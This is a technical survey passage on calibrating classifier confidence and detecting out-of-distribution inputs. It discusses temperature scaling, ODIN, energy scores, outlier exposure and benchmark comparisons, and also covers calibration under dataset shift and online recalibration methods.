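AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of confidence leaves it unchanged, however badly it distorts the values. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrates this with two simulated models that give the same answers. The first model's confidence equals its true chance p of being right, while the second's is 0.9 + 0.1p, which is never below 0.9. Over 10,000 predictions, the first had an ECE of 0.02 and the second 0.45, but both had an AUROC of 0.82 for telling right answers from wrong ones. The same reasoning applies to telling in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones, such as animals from bicycles.

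Many calibration methods work this way. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing function from old confidence to new confidence. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that such methods can correct the values without improving the order. They can also make the order less useful, because binning gives every input in a bin the same score. Histogram binning with a single bin would produce the constant confidence of 0.81 on the mixture.

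### Temperature scaling can change the ranking

Temperature scaling can change how well confidence separates inputs when there are more than two classes, but not when there are only two. Researchers often claim, without making this distinction, that it has no effect. Bernhardt and colleagues say this about failure detection, on the grounds that the method only rescales the outputs.

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap d between the larger logit and the smaller one:

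confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

At any temperature, a larger gap gives a higher confidence, so the ranking of inputs never changes. With more classes, confidence depends on the gap between the top logit and each of the others:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d₁ / T) + exp(−d₂ / T) + …)

Now a change of temperature can alter the order. Take two photographs and three classes:

| Logits | Gaps to the top logit | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
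|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −10 | 1 and 13 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 2 and 2 | 0.787 | 0.576 |

The first photograph has one close rival class and one with a much lower score. The second has two moderate rivals. At a low temperature, the closest rival matters most, so the second photograph gets the higher confidence. Raising the temperature gives more weight to the other rivals, and above a T of about 1.44 the first photograph gets the higher confidence.

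Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes for one input but may change the order across inputs. Both *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) and *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) make this distinction. The 2025 paper gives an example with four classes and three images, in which one image ranks first at a temperature of 0.3, second at 1 and last at 3.

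Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower AUROC and FPR95. The method chooses T to fit the labels of familiar inputs, which does not favour a ranking that puts bicycles last. Rabanser and Papernot cite work in which temperature scaling slightly improved the ranking of right answers over wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling slightly worsened this ranking when they fitted T on held-out data. AUROC fell in every test, by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, across three networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

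Comparisons between detectors can also depend on the temperature, which sets the scale of a network's logits. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that rescaling the logits can make a softmax-based score look better or worse without changing the network's accuracy, and that no scale between the extremes is a natural choice.

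## How do the baseline detectors turn confidence into an alarm?

The usual baseline detectors all flag inputs that score below a threshold, but they compute the score differently. Some leave the classifier unchanged, while others retrain it to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the oldest of these methods in 2016. It uses the trained network's confidence, which is its largest softmax output, as the score.

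*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls their method a baseline that is still not trivial to beat. They tried it on images, text and speech. Some of their original results:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
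|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Letters in various typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | Five other newsgroup topics | 75% | 65% |

The method doesn't change the network's confidence, so it can't improve calibration. The digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, where no answer could be right. Detection still worked fairly well because real digits usually got even higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that softmax probabilities are misleading on their own, even though comparing them across inputs is useful.

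### ODIN

Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks) in 2017. It also works with a trained network, but it uses a very high temperature and slightly alters each image:

1. Divide the logits by a large T, typically 1,000, and apply softmax.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the logarithm of the confidence.
3. Change every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the confidence.
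4. Run the altered image through the network, divide the logits by T again, and use the largest softmax output as the score.

To see what the temperature does, write z₁, …, z_K for the logits of the K classes, z_max for the largest and z̄ for their mean. In this notation, the previous section's formula for confidence becomes

confidence = 1 / Σⱼ exp(−(z_max − zⱼ) / T)

When T is large, every exponent is close to 0, and exp(−a) is approximately 1 − a for small a. The gaps between the largest logit and each of the K logits add up to K(z_max − z̄), so the sum is approximately K(1 − (z_max − z̄) / T). Since 1 / (1 − a) is approximately 1 + a,

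confidence ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z̄) / T)

K and T are the same for every image, so apart from its pixel changes, ODIN ranks images by how far the largest logit exceeds the mean logit.

At T = 1,000, the resulting confidence is very badly calibrated. The cat photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0 gets 0.3337, barely above the minimum of one third. A 100-layer DenseNet from Liang and colleagues classified about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but an image whose largest logit is 20 above the mean gets a confidence of only 0.102, so the network's ECE would be about 0.85.

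The ranking can still be better than at T = 1. Liang and colleagues noticed that a photograph of a dog tends to give "cat" a fairly high logit too, while unrelated classes such as "truck" get much lower ones. An unfamiliar image may have one large logit while the rest are close together. The animal network could behave like this:

| | Photograph of a dog | Photograph of a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for dog, cat and horse | 8, 7, −3 | 1, 1, 3 |
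| Confidence at T = 1 | 0.731 | 0.787 |
| Confidence at T = 1,000 | 0.3347 | 0.3338 |
| Largest logit | 8 | 3 |
| Logarithm of the summed exponentials | 8.31 | 3.24 |

As in the previous section's example, the higher temperature gives more weight to the lower logits, here the very low one for "horse", so the dog ends up with the higher score.

The pixel changes also help separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For small ε, they raise the logarithm of the confidence by about ε times the sum of its absolute gradients over all pixels. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so the scores of those images rise more. The changes raise confidence whether or not the answer is right, so they aren't meant to improve calibration either.

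In the original tests, ODIN reduced the DenseNet's FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% when the unfamiliar images were crops from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset. It helped far less when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the familiar ones. Liang and colleagues trained three networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unfamiliar. FPR95 was 80–84% with plain confidence and 78–81% with ODIN.

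Liang and colleagues also tuned T and ε for each test collection on 1,000 of its own images, though they reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. Someone who installs a detector may have no examples of the images it will need to catch. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that tuning on each test collection gives a different ε for each kind of unfamiliar image, and it proposes a way to choose ε using only familiar images.

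### Maximum logit and energy

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that ODIN works mainly because its high temperature turns the softmax score back into a measure of the logits. Later detectors use the logits directly. The simplest uses the largest logit as the score. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) found that this detector beat earlier methods on all the large-scale tasks tested there.

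Another detector uses the energy of an input, which is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, so the detector uses −E(x) as its score. This is the last row of the table above. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how energy relates to confidence:

log(confidence) = z_max + E(x)

On familiar inputs, z_max tends to be higher and E(x) lower, so they partly cancel when added. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) argues that this makes confidence a worse detector than energy. In its example, a familiar image and a picture of house numbers get confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

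Neither the largest logit nor the energy is a probability of being right, so neither can be calibrated or miscalibrated. Adding 5 to every logit for a photograph raises both scores by 5 but leaves the softmax outputs unchanged. Two networks could therefore have identical, perfectly calibrated confidences and still rank photographs differently by energy.

*TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes get larger logits than others on familiar data even when the evidence for them is no stronger, which distorts the energy score. It subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, then combines the result with other signals.

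### Training the network to be unsure

The methods so far depend on a network that already treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Another approach trains the network to do so, by showing it outliers (examples from outside its classes) and rewarding it for giving all classes the same probability. For an outlier, the training loss is

−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the softmax output for class k. If the animal network gives an outlier the outputs 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, this loss is 1.41. The minimum is 1.10, which the network reaches when all three outputs are one third. Familiar images keep the usual cross-entropy loss.

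Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used an equivalent loss. They first tried it with real images as outliers:

| Familiar images | Outliers in training | Unfamiliar test images | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 64.6% | 100.0% |
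| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | House numbers | 46.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 39.6% | 31.8% |

Training the house-number network to be less confident on photographs of animals and vehicles also lowered its confidence on other photographs. But when the CIFAR-10 network was trained the same way on house numbers, its confidence fell only on house numbers, and it got worse at detecting Tiny ImageNet images. Even without this training, the CIFAR-10 network did worse than guessing, far below the 95% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for a different network and different images.

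Lee and colleagues then replaced the real outliers with artificial ones. They adapted a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real training images. They trained the generator to produce images that the discriminator would mistake for training images but that the classifier would label with low confidence. This combination favours images at the edge of the training distribution. They alternated between training the three networks, so that the generator kept supplying borderline images on which the classifier could learn to give low confidence.

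When the unfamiliar images were photographs of scenes, this reduced FPR95 from 86.0% to 60.9% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 53.7% to 1.1% for the house-number network. The paper's title calls the classifiers "confidence-calibrated", but its main experiments measure detection and classification accuracy, not whether confidence matches accuracy.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that a large and varied collection of real images works better than a generator. For most of their image experiments, they took a trained classifier and trained it for ten more passes over its data, adding outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, or from a large version of ImageNet. They kept the outliers separate from the unfamiliar test images. Their original AUROCs, averaged over many kinds of unfamiliar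 image, were:

| Familiar images | Plain confidence | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |

The averages don't show some failures. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar images and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar ones, AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. The results also depended on the variety of outliers used in training. Training on familiar images with added noise did not teach the network to detect new kinds of outlier.

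Hendrycks and colleagues also retrained Lee and colleagues' system with its default settings, without tuning it to each test collection. On CIFAR-10, the system raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training with real outliers raised AUROC to 97.2%.

Unlike ODIN, outlier exposure can improve calibration on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Take the blurry photograph from the previous section, which an ideal classifier of animals calls a cat with a confidence of 0.90, although it has a 90% chance of showing a bicycle and only a 9% chance of showing a cat. If training includes outliers in the same proportion as they occur in use and weights them equally, the loss is lowest when each class gets

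pₖ = P(k | x) + u/K

where P(k | x) is the chance that the photograph shows class k, and u is the chance that it shows something unfamiliar. The confidence in "cat" is then 0.09 + 0.90/3 = 0.39. The photograph that certainly shows an animal, and has a 60% chance of showing a cat, keeps its confidence of 0.60. A threshold can now flag the probable bicycle first. But 0.39 is still well above the true 9% chance that "cat" is right, because softmax spreads the bicycle's share over the three animals.

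Hendrycks and colleagues measured this kind of calibration on test sets that were half familiar and half unfamiliar images. Both the original and retrained networks used temperature scaling fitted on familiar images. Their measure resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging, then takes the square root. Outlier exposure reduced this error from 19.4% to 9.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 8.2% for CIFAR-100. Stretching the confidence scale so that 1/K became 0 reduced the CIFAR-10 figure further, to 6.7%. Because the test sets were evenly mixed, these results don't show whether confidence on CIFAR-10 images alone became more accurate, or how well calibrated the network would be if unfamiliar images were rare.

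Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to control confidence on familiar images as well. They first train the network normally and record its accuracy on the training images, A. They then train it further with a loss that has three parts:

- the usual cross-entropy on familiar images
- the squared difference between A and the average confidence on familiar images
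- the sum of the absolute differences between each softmax output and 1/K on outliers

They report better detection than ordinary outlier exposure on both images and text. But the added term is a weak form of calibration because it only compares average confidence with overall accuracy. Overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others, as in ECE with a single bin. The term also uses training accuracy, so if a network gets 99% of its training images right but only 78% of new ones, it pushes average confidence towards 99%.

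Outliers can also be used to train a score that is separate from the class probabilities. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* includes a version that trains the network to give familiar images low energy and outliers high energy. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that an ideal network trained this way has the same class probabilities as an ordinary ideal classifier. Its negative energy is a linear function of the probability that the input is familiar. In the ideal case, the blurry photograph therefore keeps its confidence of 0.90 in "cat", and only the energy indicates that it probably shows something else.

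### A separate output for confidence

DeVries and Taylor train a network to produce its own confidence score, without using any outliers in training. They compare the network to a student who can ask for hints in a test but loses a few marks for each one. A student who does this well asks for hints mainly on the questions they would otherwise get wrong, so the number of hints shows how unsure they were.

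The network gets a second output branch next to the one for the classes. For each image, this branch produces a number c between 0 and 1. During training, the network's class probabilities p are mixed with the correct answer y, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

p′ = c p + (1 − c) y

A low c therefore gives the network a large hint. The total loss is

−log p′(true class) − λ log c

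The second term penalizes the network for using the hint, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero at c = 1, where the network gets no help, and grows without limit as c approaches 0, where the network gets the full answer.

This loss makes c rise with the chance of being right, but it doesn't make the two equal. Suppose the network puts all its probability on one class and is right a share q of the time. When it is right, its loss is −λ log c. When it is wrong, its loss is −log(1 − c) − λ log c. The average loss is lowest at

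c = λ / (λ + 1 − q)

| Chance of being right, q | Best c when λ = 0.1 | Best c when λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Both columns rank the inputs correctly, but c equals q only when q is 1 or happens to equal λ.

DeVries and Taylor also found that c tended to drift towards 1 for every image. To prevent this, they set a budget β for the average value of −log c. They raise λ to penalize hints more heavily when the average exceeds β, and lower λ when it falls below β. Their main experiments used β = 0.3, which corresponds to a typical c of about 0.74. The budget pulls c towards this level whether the network gets 75% or 95% of its training images right. They chose this β so that the best detection threshold would be near 0.5, which they considered intuitive for users.

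Two further changes kept the branch useful. The first gave the network hints only half the time, so that it still had to learn difficult images. The second hid random parts of the training images, because a network that makes no mistakes in training has no examples from which to learn low confidence.

On CIFAR-10, the 13-layer network VGG13 had an FPR95 of 41.6% with ordinary softmax confidence, measured against all the real unfamiliar images together. Adding the confidence branch reduced this to 19.2% and raised AUROC from 93.9% to 97.1%. DeVries and Taylor then added pixel changes like ODIN's and compared the result with ODIN. The branch did better in every test except DenseNet on CIFAR-10, one of six, where the branch's FPR95 was 16.2% and ODIN's was 7.8%.

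They also chose a detection threshold without using any unfamiliar images, by taking the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar images. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the average of the two error rates (rejecting familiar images and accepting unfamiliar ones) rose only from 9.1% to 10.8%. For DenseNet it rose from 10.9% to 12.7%, which was worse than plain confidence at 11.8%.

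DeVries and Taylor call choosing the threshold this way "calibrating" the detector, but it doesn't make c match the probability that a prediction is correct. Their detection metrics all measure how well familiar images are separated from unfamiliar ones, and none compares c with accuracy. The paper therefore shows that a learned score can separate the two better than softmax confidence. It doesn't show that calibration helps detection, although Karandikar and colleagues cite it as evidence of that.

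### How the baselines rank in later comparisons

The original results are hard to compare because the papers used different networks, test images and tuning rules. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods under common rules. It tuned detectors on unfamiliar classes that did not appear in the final test. It also dropped the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scene images, because visible artifacts made them too easy to detect. Both resized sets were in the original tests of ODIN and of DeVries and Taylor's method.

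The benchmark separates near-OOD images, which are hard to distinguish from the familiar ones, from far-OOD images, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near group includes CIFAR-100, and the far group includes digits and textures. The AUROCs of the baselines, in per cent, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
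| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 88.1 | 91.0 | 80.9 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Confidence branch | 89.8 | 92.9 | 71.6 | 70.7 | 83.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | not tested | not tested |

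ODIN did not keep its large original advantage. It did worse than plain confidence on near-OOD images in all three collections, though it helped with far-OOD images on ImageNet. The confidence branch helped on CIFAR-10 but did much worse than plain confidence on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In a 2018 retest by Hendrycks and colleagues, the branch had raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but lowered it slightly on Tiny ImageNet.

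Ordinary temperature scaling, a calibration method, improved detection in every column, by up to 2.3 points. We can infer little from this small gain about whether better calibrated networks are better detectors in general. On far-OOD images from ImageNet, energy and the largest logit gained about twice as much without producing probabilities.

Outlier exposure was the best of these baselines wherever the table has a result for it. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lead on CIFAR-100 to training outliers that resembled some of the test images. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, though, it was slightly worse than plain confidence at detecting far-OOD images (89.0% against 90.1%).

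No method performed best in every test. ASH, another method for networks that are already trained, reached 95.7% on far-OOD images for ImageNet but only 78.5% on those for CIFAR-10. The best near-OOD result on ImageNet, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with training on altered copies of the images. Newer detectors still use energy as a component, and *TriScore* still describes it as stronger than maximum softmax probability in many large-scale settings. The benchmark supports this for far-OOD images on ImageNet, but the two scored almost the same on near-OOD images.

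Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test that counted corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes as familiar. The near-OOD AUROC of plain confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also lost more than ten points. They consider this a failure because a person would not call a dog in a blurry photograph an unknown object. But the network's accuracy on the familiar photographs also fell, from 76% to 54%, so a calibrated network should have been less confident about many of them.

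## Can confidence stay calibrated when the inputs change?

When a network makes more mistakes on blurred or restyled photographs, its confidence should fall at the same rate as its accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in an early large study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained ResNets on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths.

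Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images kept expected calibration error (ECE) low under mild distortion, but ECE rose significantly as the distortion grew stronger. Temperature scaling still did better than no correction.

A single value of T can't correct for such a change. In the earlier example, the animal network gave logits of 4, 2 and 0, was right 67% of the time and needed a T of 2. Suppose that at night it gives the same logits but is right only 51% of the time. With T still at 2, its confidence stays at 0.67. A T of 4 would lower it to 0.51, but no one could work that out from daytime photographs. Real logits may shrink on distorted images, which also lowers confidence, but in these tests that wasn't enough to keep the networks calibrated.

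Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks trained from different random weights, stayed better calibrated under strong distortions. Ovadia and colleagues mostly used ten networks, though five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the benefit didn't come from size alone.

### Improving calibration without new labels

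Karandikar and colleagues add a calibration penalty to the training loss. One penalty is their smoothed ECE, in which each prediction belongs partly to several bins. The share of a prediction with confidence c that goes to bin j is proportional to

exp(−(c − ξⱼ)² / τ)

where ξⱼ is the centre of the bin and τ sets how far the bins overlap. With five equal bins, a confidence of 0.79 would normally count only towards the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. With τ = 0.01, 60% of it counts towards that bin and 40% towards the next one. These shares change smoothly as the confidence changes, as training requires. Their other penalty discourages answers that are right but uncertain or wrong but certain.

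On ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, the best combination had an ECE of 1.57%, compared with 5.36% for standard training with temperature scaling. (ECE here is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy.) Under shift, at least one calibration-oriented loss generally beat standard training with temperature scaling, but no single loss was always best. On distorted CIFAR images, the best results came from older methods that had done worse than the new penalties on clean images.

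They also chose T by minimising the smoothed ECE instead of cross-entropy, which usually improved calibration under shift. But the differences between training methods were small compared with the effect of a large shift. On ImageNet, the four methods they compared had ECEs of about 2% to 4% on ordinary photographs and 22% to 24% on artistic renditions.

Artificial distortions may not represent the changes in inputs that occur when a network is used. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as new medical scanners, new staining methods for tissue slides and photographs from new places. Without any correction after training, models that combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards a network for spreading its probabilities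 across classes, were the best calibrated under shift on seven of the eight tasks, as measured by ECE.

For a single model, the most reliable correction was to add unrelated images to the held-out set used for calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues added one photograph of a texture for about every ten familiar images, and this helped even when the model was classifying mammograms. Ordinary temperature scaling with these textures worked at least as well as a method designed for shifted data.

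The textures probably help by raising T. Suppose we add ten texture photographs to the animal network's 100 held-out photographs and label each as equally likely to be any of the three animals. If the network gives them the same logits of 4, 2 and 0, the best T rises from about 2.0 to 2.2, and confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.63. The lower confidence is closer to the 51% accuracy at night but further from the 67% accuracy by day. Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar trade-off on several tasks, where calibration improved under shift but worsened on familiar images.

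Ensembles were again better calibrated than single models, but adding textures often made their calibration worse. An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, so a further reduction may make it too low. The best approach for ensembles was to apply ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging. Models that started from large pretrained networks were also better calibrated under shift, whichever correction the researchers used.

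None of these methods measures how far accuracy has fallen on the new inputs. Someone has to label some of those inputs to measure the drop directly.

### A class for the classifier's mistakes

Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, use such labels to train a small second network, the calibrator. It takes the K logits of the original classifier and produces K + 1 probabilities. The extra class stands for "the classifier got this wrong". For the animal network, the training labels would be:

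| Photograph | Classifier's answer | Label for the calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Cat | Dog | Wrong |
| Bicycle | Cat | Wrong |

Write μₖ for the calibrator's probability of class k and μ_wrong for that of the extra class. The loss depends on whether the classifier was right:

- if it was right and the true class is y, the loss is −log μ_y − λ₁ log(1 − μ_wrong)
- if it was wrong, the loss is −λ₂ log μ_wrong

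The λ₁ term discourages the calibrator from treating right answers as mistakes, and λ₂ sets how much the actual mistakes count.

The classifier keeps its original answer, ŷ. Both 1 − μ_ŷ and μ_wrong can serve as estimates of the chance that this answer is wrong, so Shao and colleagues combine them in one of two ways:

confidence = 1 − √((1 − μ_ŷ) × μ_wrong), or
confidence = √(μ_ŷ × (1 − μ_wrong))

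The method uses whichever of the two formulas works better on a small labelled validation set. If the classifier says "cat" and the calibrator gives 0.60 to "cat" and 0.30 to "wrong", both formulas give a confidence of about 0.65. If the classifier calls a bicycle "cat" and the calibrator gives 0.05 to "cat" and 0.93 to "wrong", both give about 0.06. An ordinary softmax over three animals always gives its top class at least one third, but this confidence can fall below that.

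The main tests used mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images. In one, 70% of the images came from CIFAR-10, on which the classifier had trained, and 30% from CIFAR-100, mostly from classes it had never learned. Another mixture swapped the two collections. The results for a VGG16 classifier were as follows, with AUROC measuring how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Method | CIFAR-10 mixture, ECE | CIFAR-10 mixture, AUROC | CIFAR-100 mixture, ECE | CIFAR-100 mixture, AUROC |
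|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.3% | 0.923 | 16.5% | 0.890 |
| Temperature scaling | 14.4% | 0.927 | 8.9% | 0.890 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 15.9% | 0.923 | 3.2% | 0.784 |
| Extra class | 2.0% | 0.940 | 3.1% | 0.936 |
| Extra class, transferred | 3.1% | 0.894 | 2.6% | 0.919 |

The classifier was right on 71% of the CIFAR-10 mixture, so it probably got nearly all the familiar images right and nearly all the others wrong. The AUROC on this mixture therefore roughly measures OOD detection, and the extra class improved it. Better calibration can't fully explain the improvement, because on the CIFAR-100 mixture, Dirichlet calibration (a more flexible relative of temperature scaling) reached almost the same ECE as the extra class but made the ranking much worse. The extra class could also learn what the unfamiliar images' logits looked like, an advantage similar to that of outlier exposure.

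These results depend on labelled examples from the new data. Every method in the table except the transferred one used 30,000 labelled images from the mixture, so even temperature scaling had an advantage it usually lacks. The transferred version first trains on rotated, shifted and zoomed images, then adjusts T and its last layer on 320 labelled images from the new mixture, with 200 more for choosing settings. It was well calibrated, but on the CIFAR-10 mixture its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the uncorrected confidence did.

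### Giving "unknown" a probability

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, also add a class, but theirs means "unknown" and needs no examples from outside the training distribution. They start from any detection score u(x) that is higher for stranger inputs. The usual approach sets a threshold on this score, rejects everything above it with complete certainty, and classifies the rest as if nothing unfamiliar could remain. Their method replaces this with a probability:

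1. Score a labelled validation set of familiar images.
2. Relabel the 5% with the highest scores as "unknown".
3. Fit a nonlinear function that turns u(x) into an extra logit, by minimising cross-entropy on the relabelled set.
4. Apply softmax to the ordinary logits, after temperature scaling, together with the extra one.

For a cat photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0, adding an "unknown" logit of 1.5 gives "cat" a probability of 0.47 and "unknown" 0.29. If the photograph looked stranger and the "unknown" logit were 4, the probabilities would be 0.11 for "cat" and 0.83 for "unknown".

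Their tests count "unknown" as the right answer for images from new classes and as a mistake for shifted images of known classes. One of their detection scores is the average distance to the most similar validation images, measured inside the network. With this score, the results included:

| Test images | ECE with a threshold | ECE with the unified method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 7.3% | 6.5% |
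| Images from new classes (iNaturalist) | 19.6% | 14.6% |
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 55.0% | 56.6% |
| Artistic renditions of ImageNet classes | 54.5% | 57.4% |

The method helped with new classes but not with covariate shift, where both approaches were very badly calibrated. With the other three detection scores tested, it made little difference under covariate shift. This is unsurprising, because the "unknown" examples in step 2 are actually unusual familiar images, and their share is always 5%. Neither provides information about how often new classes will appear or how many mistakes the network will make on corrupted photographs. The method flags unfamiliar inputs, but it relies on the detection score to distinguish them from familiar ones.

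### Recalibrating as the answers arrive

A calibrator trained on one batch of new data may fail when the data change again. Kuleshov and Ermon allow the inputs to keep changing in any way at all, as long as the true label arrives after each prediction. Their example is a medical system that estimates each patient's risk of a disease and later learns whether the patient was ill. For each patient, the method works as follows:

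1. The existing model gives a raw probability of illness, such as 0.83.
2. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal buckets and finds the one that contains this number, such as 0.8 to 0.9.
3. Each bucket has its own calibration routine, which chooses a new probability using only the past outcomes in that bucket.
4. The system reports the new probability.
5. When the true label arrives, that bucket's routine updates itself.

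If only 60% of the patients in this bucket turn out to be ill, the routine moves towards 0.6.

Without the buckets, the method could end up making a constant forecast, which can be calibrated but useless. In one simulation, Kuleshov and Ermon used a raw model that gave 0.7 before every positive outcome and 0.3 before every negative one. The bucketed method learned to predict perfectly from these numbers, while a single routine that did not use them kept forecasting 0.5. Both had a low calibration error after about 300 outcomes.

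For any ε above 0, the method with fine enough buckets guarantees that the long-run calibration error is at most ε and the average loss is at most ε higher than that of the raw forecasts. Calibration error here means ECE with one bin for each value the method can forecast. The calibration bound holds because forecasts that are calibrated in every bucket are also calibrated when pooled. The loss bound holds because calibrated forecasts within a bucket do at least as well as any constant forecast, and the raw forecasts in a narrow bucket are nearly constant.

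This holds for any sequence of patients, even if an adversary who knows the method and its full history chooses them. If the adversary also knew the next forecast, calibration would be impossible, because the adversary could choose a healthy patient whenever the forecast was above 0.5 and an ill one otherwise. The routines therefore choose each forecast partly at random, so the adversary can know the odds but not which forecast will be chosen.

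A simplified example shows why randomness helps. Suppose the forecast 0.5 has so far been too low and 0.6 equally too high, and the routine tosses a coin to choose between them. If the next patient is ill, the accumulated error at 0.5 grows by 0.25 on average and the error at 0.6 shrinks by 0.20. If the patient is healthy, the error at 0.5 shrinks by 0.25 and the error at 0.6 grows by 0.30. Either way the total grows by only 0.05, and it grows by less when the two forecasts are closer together. Such a neighbouring pair always exists unless some forecast is exactly right, because a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low.

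The guarantee also requires a proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Squared error is proper, but absolute error is not. Take the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, where a calibrated forecaster that sees no pattern must settle on 1/3:

| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Always 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

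If the raw model always predicts 0, calibration increases its absolute error, so no method can guarantee both calibration and an absolute error no worse than the raw model's. Kuleshov and Ermon prove that the same problem arises for every loss that isn't proper, and that it also affects ordinary calibration on a fixed dataset.

The number of buckets grows exponentially with the number of classes, so calibrating the full list of probabilities is far more demanding when there are many. A less demanding option is to recalibrate only the confidence, treating "right" and "wrong" as the two outcomes.

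### How many labels this takes

*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) compares methods by how many rounds they need to reach a calibration error of ε while adding at most ε² to the squared loss. Each round provides one label. ε² is a natural limit because a forecast that is off by ε adds ε² to the expected squared loss.

*Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability* (2023) improved on the original method by using Blackwell's approachability theorem. The theorem gives conditions under which a player in a repeated game can steer the average result towards a target, whatever the opponent does. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) applies the same theorem to many other forms of calibration. Hu and colleagues treat calibration and loss as two targets, with a stricter tolerance for the loss.

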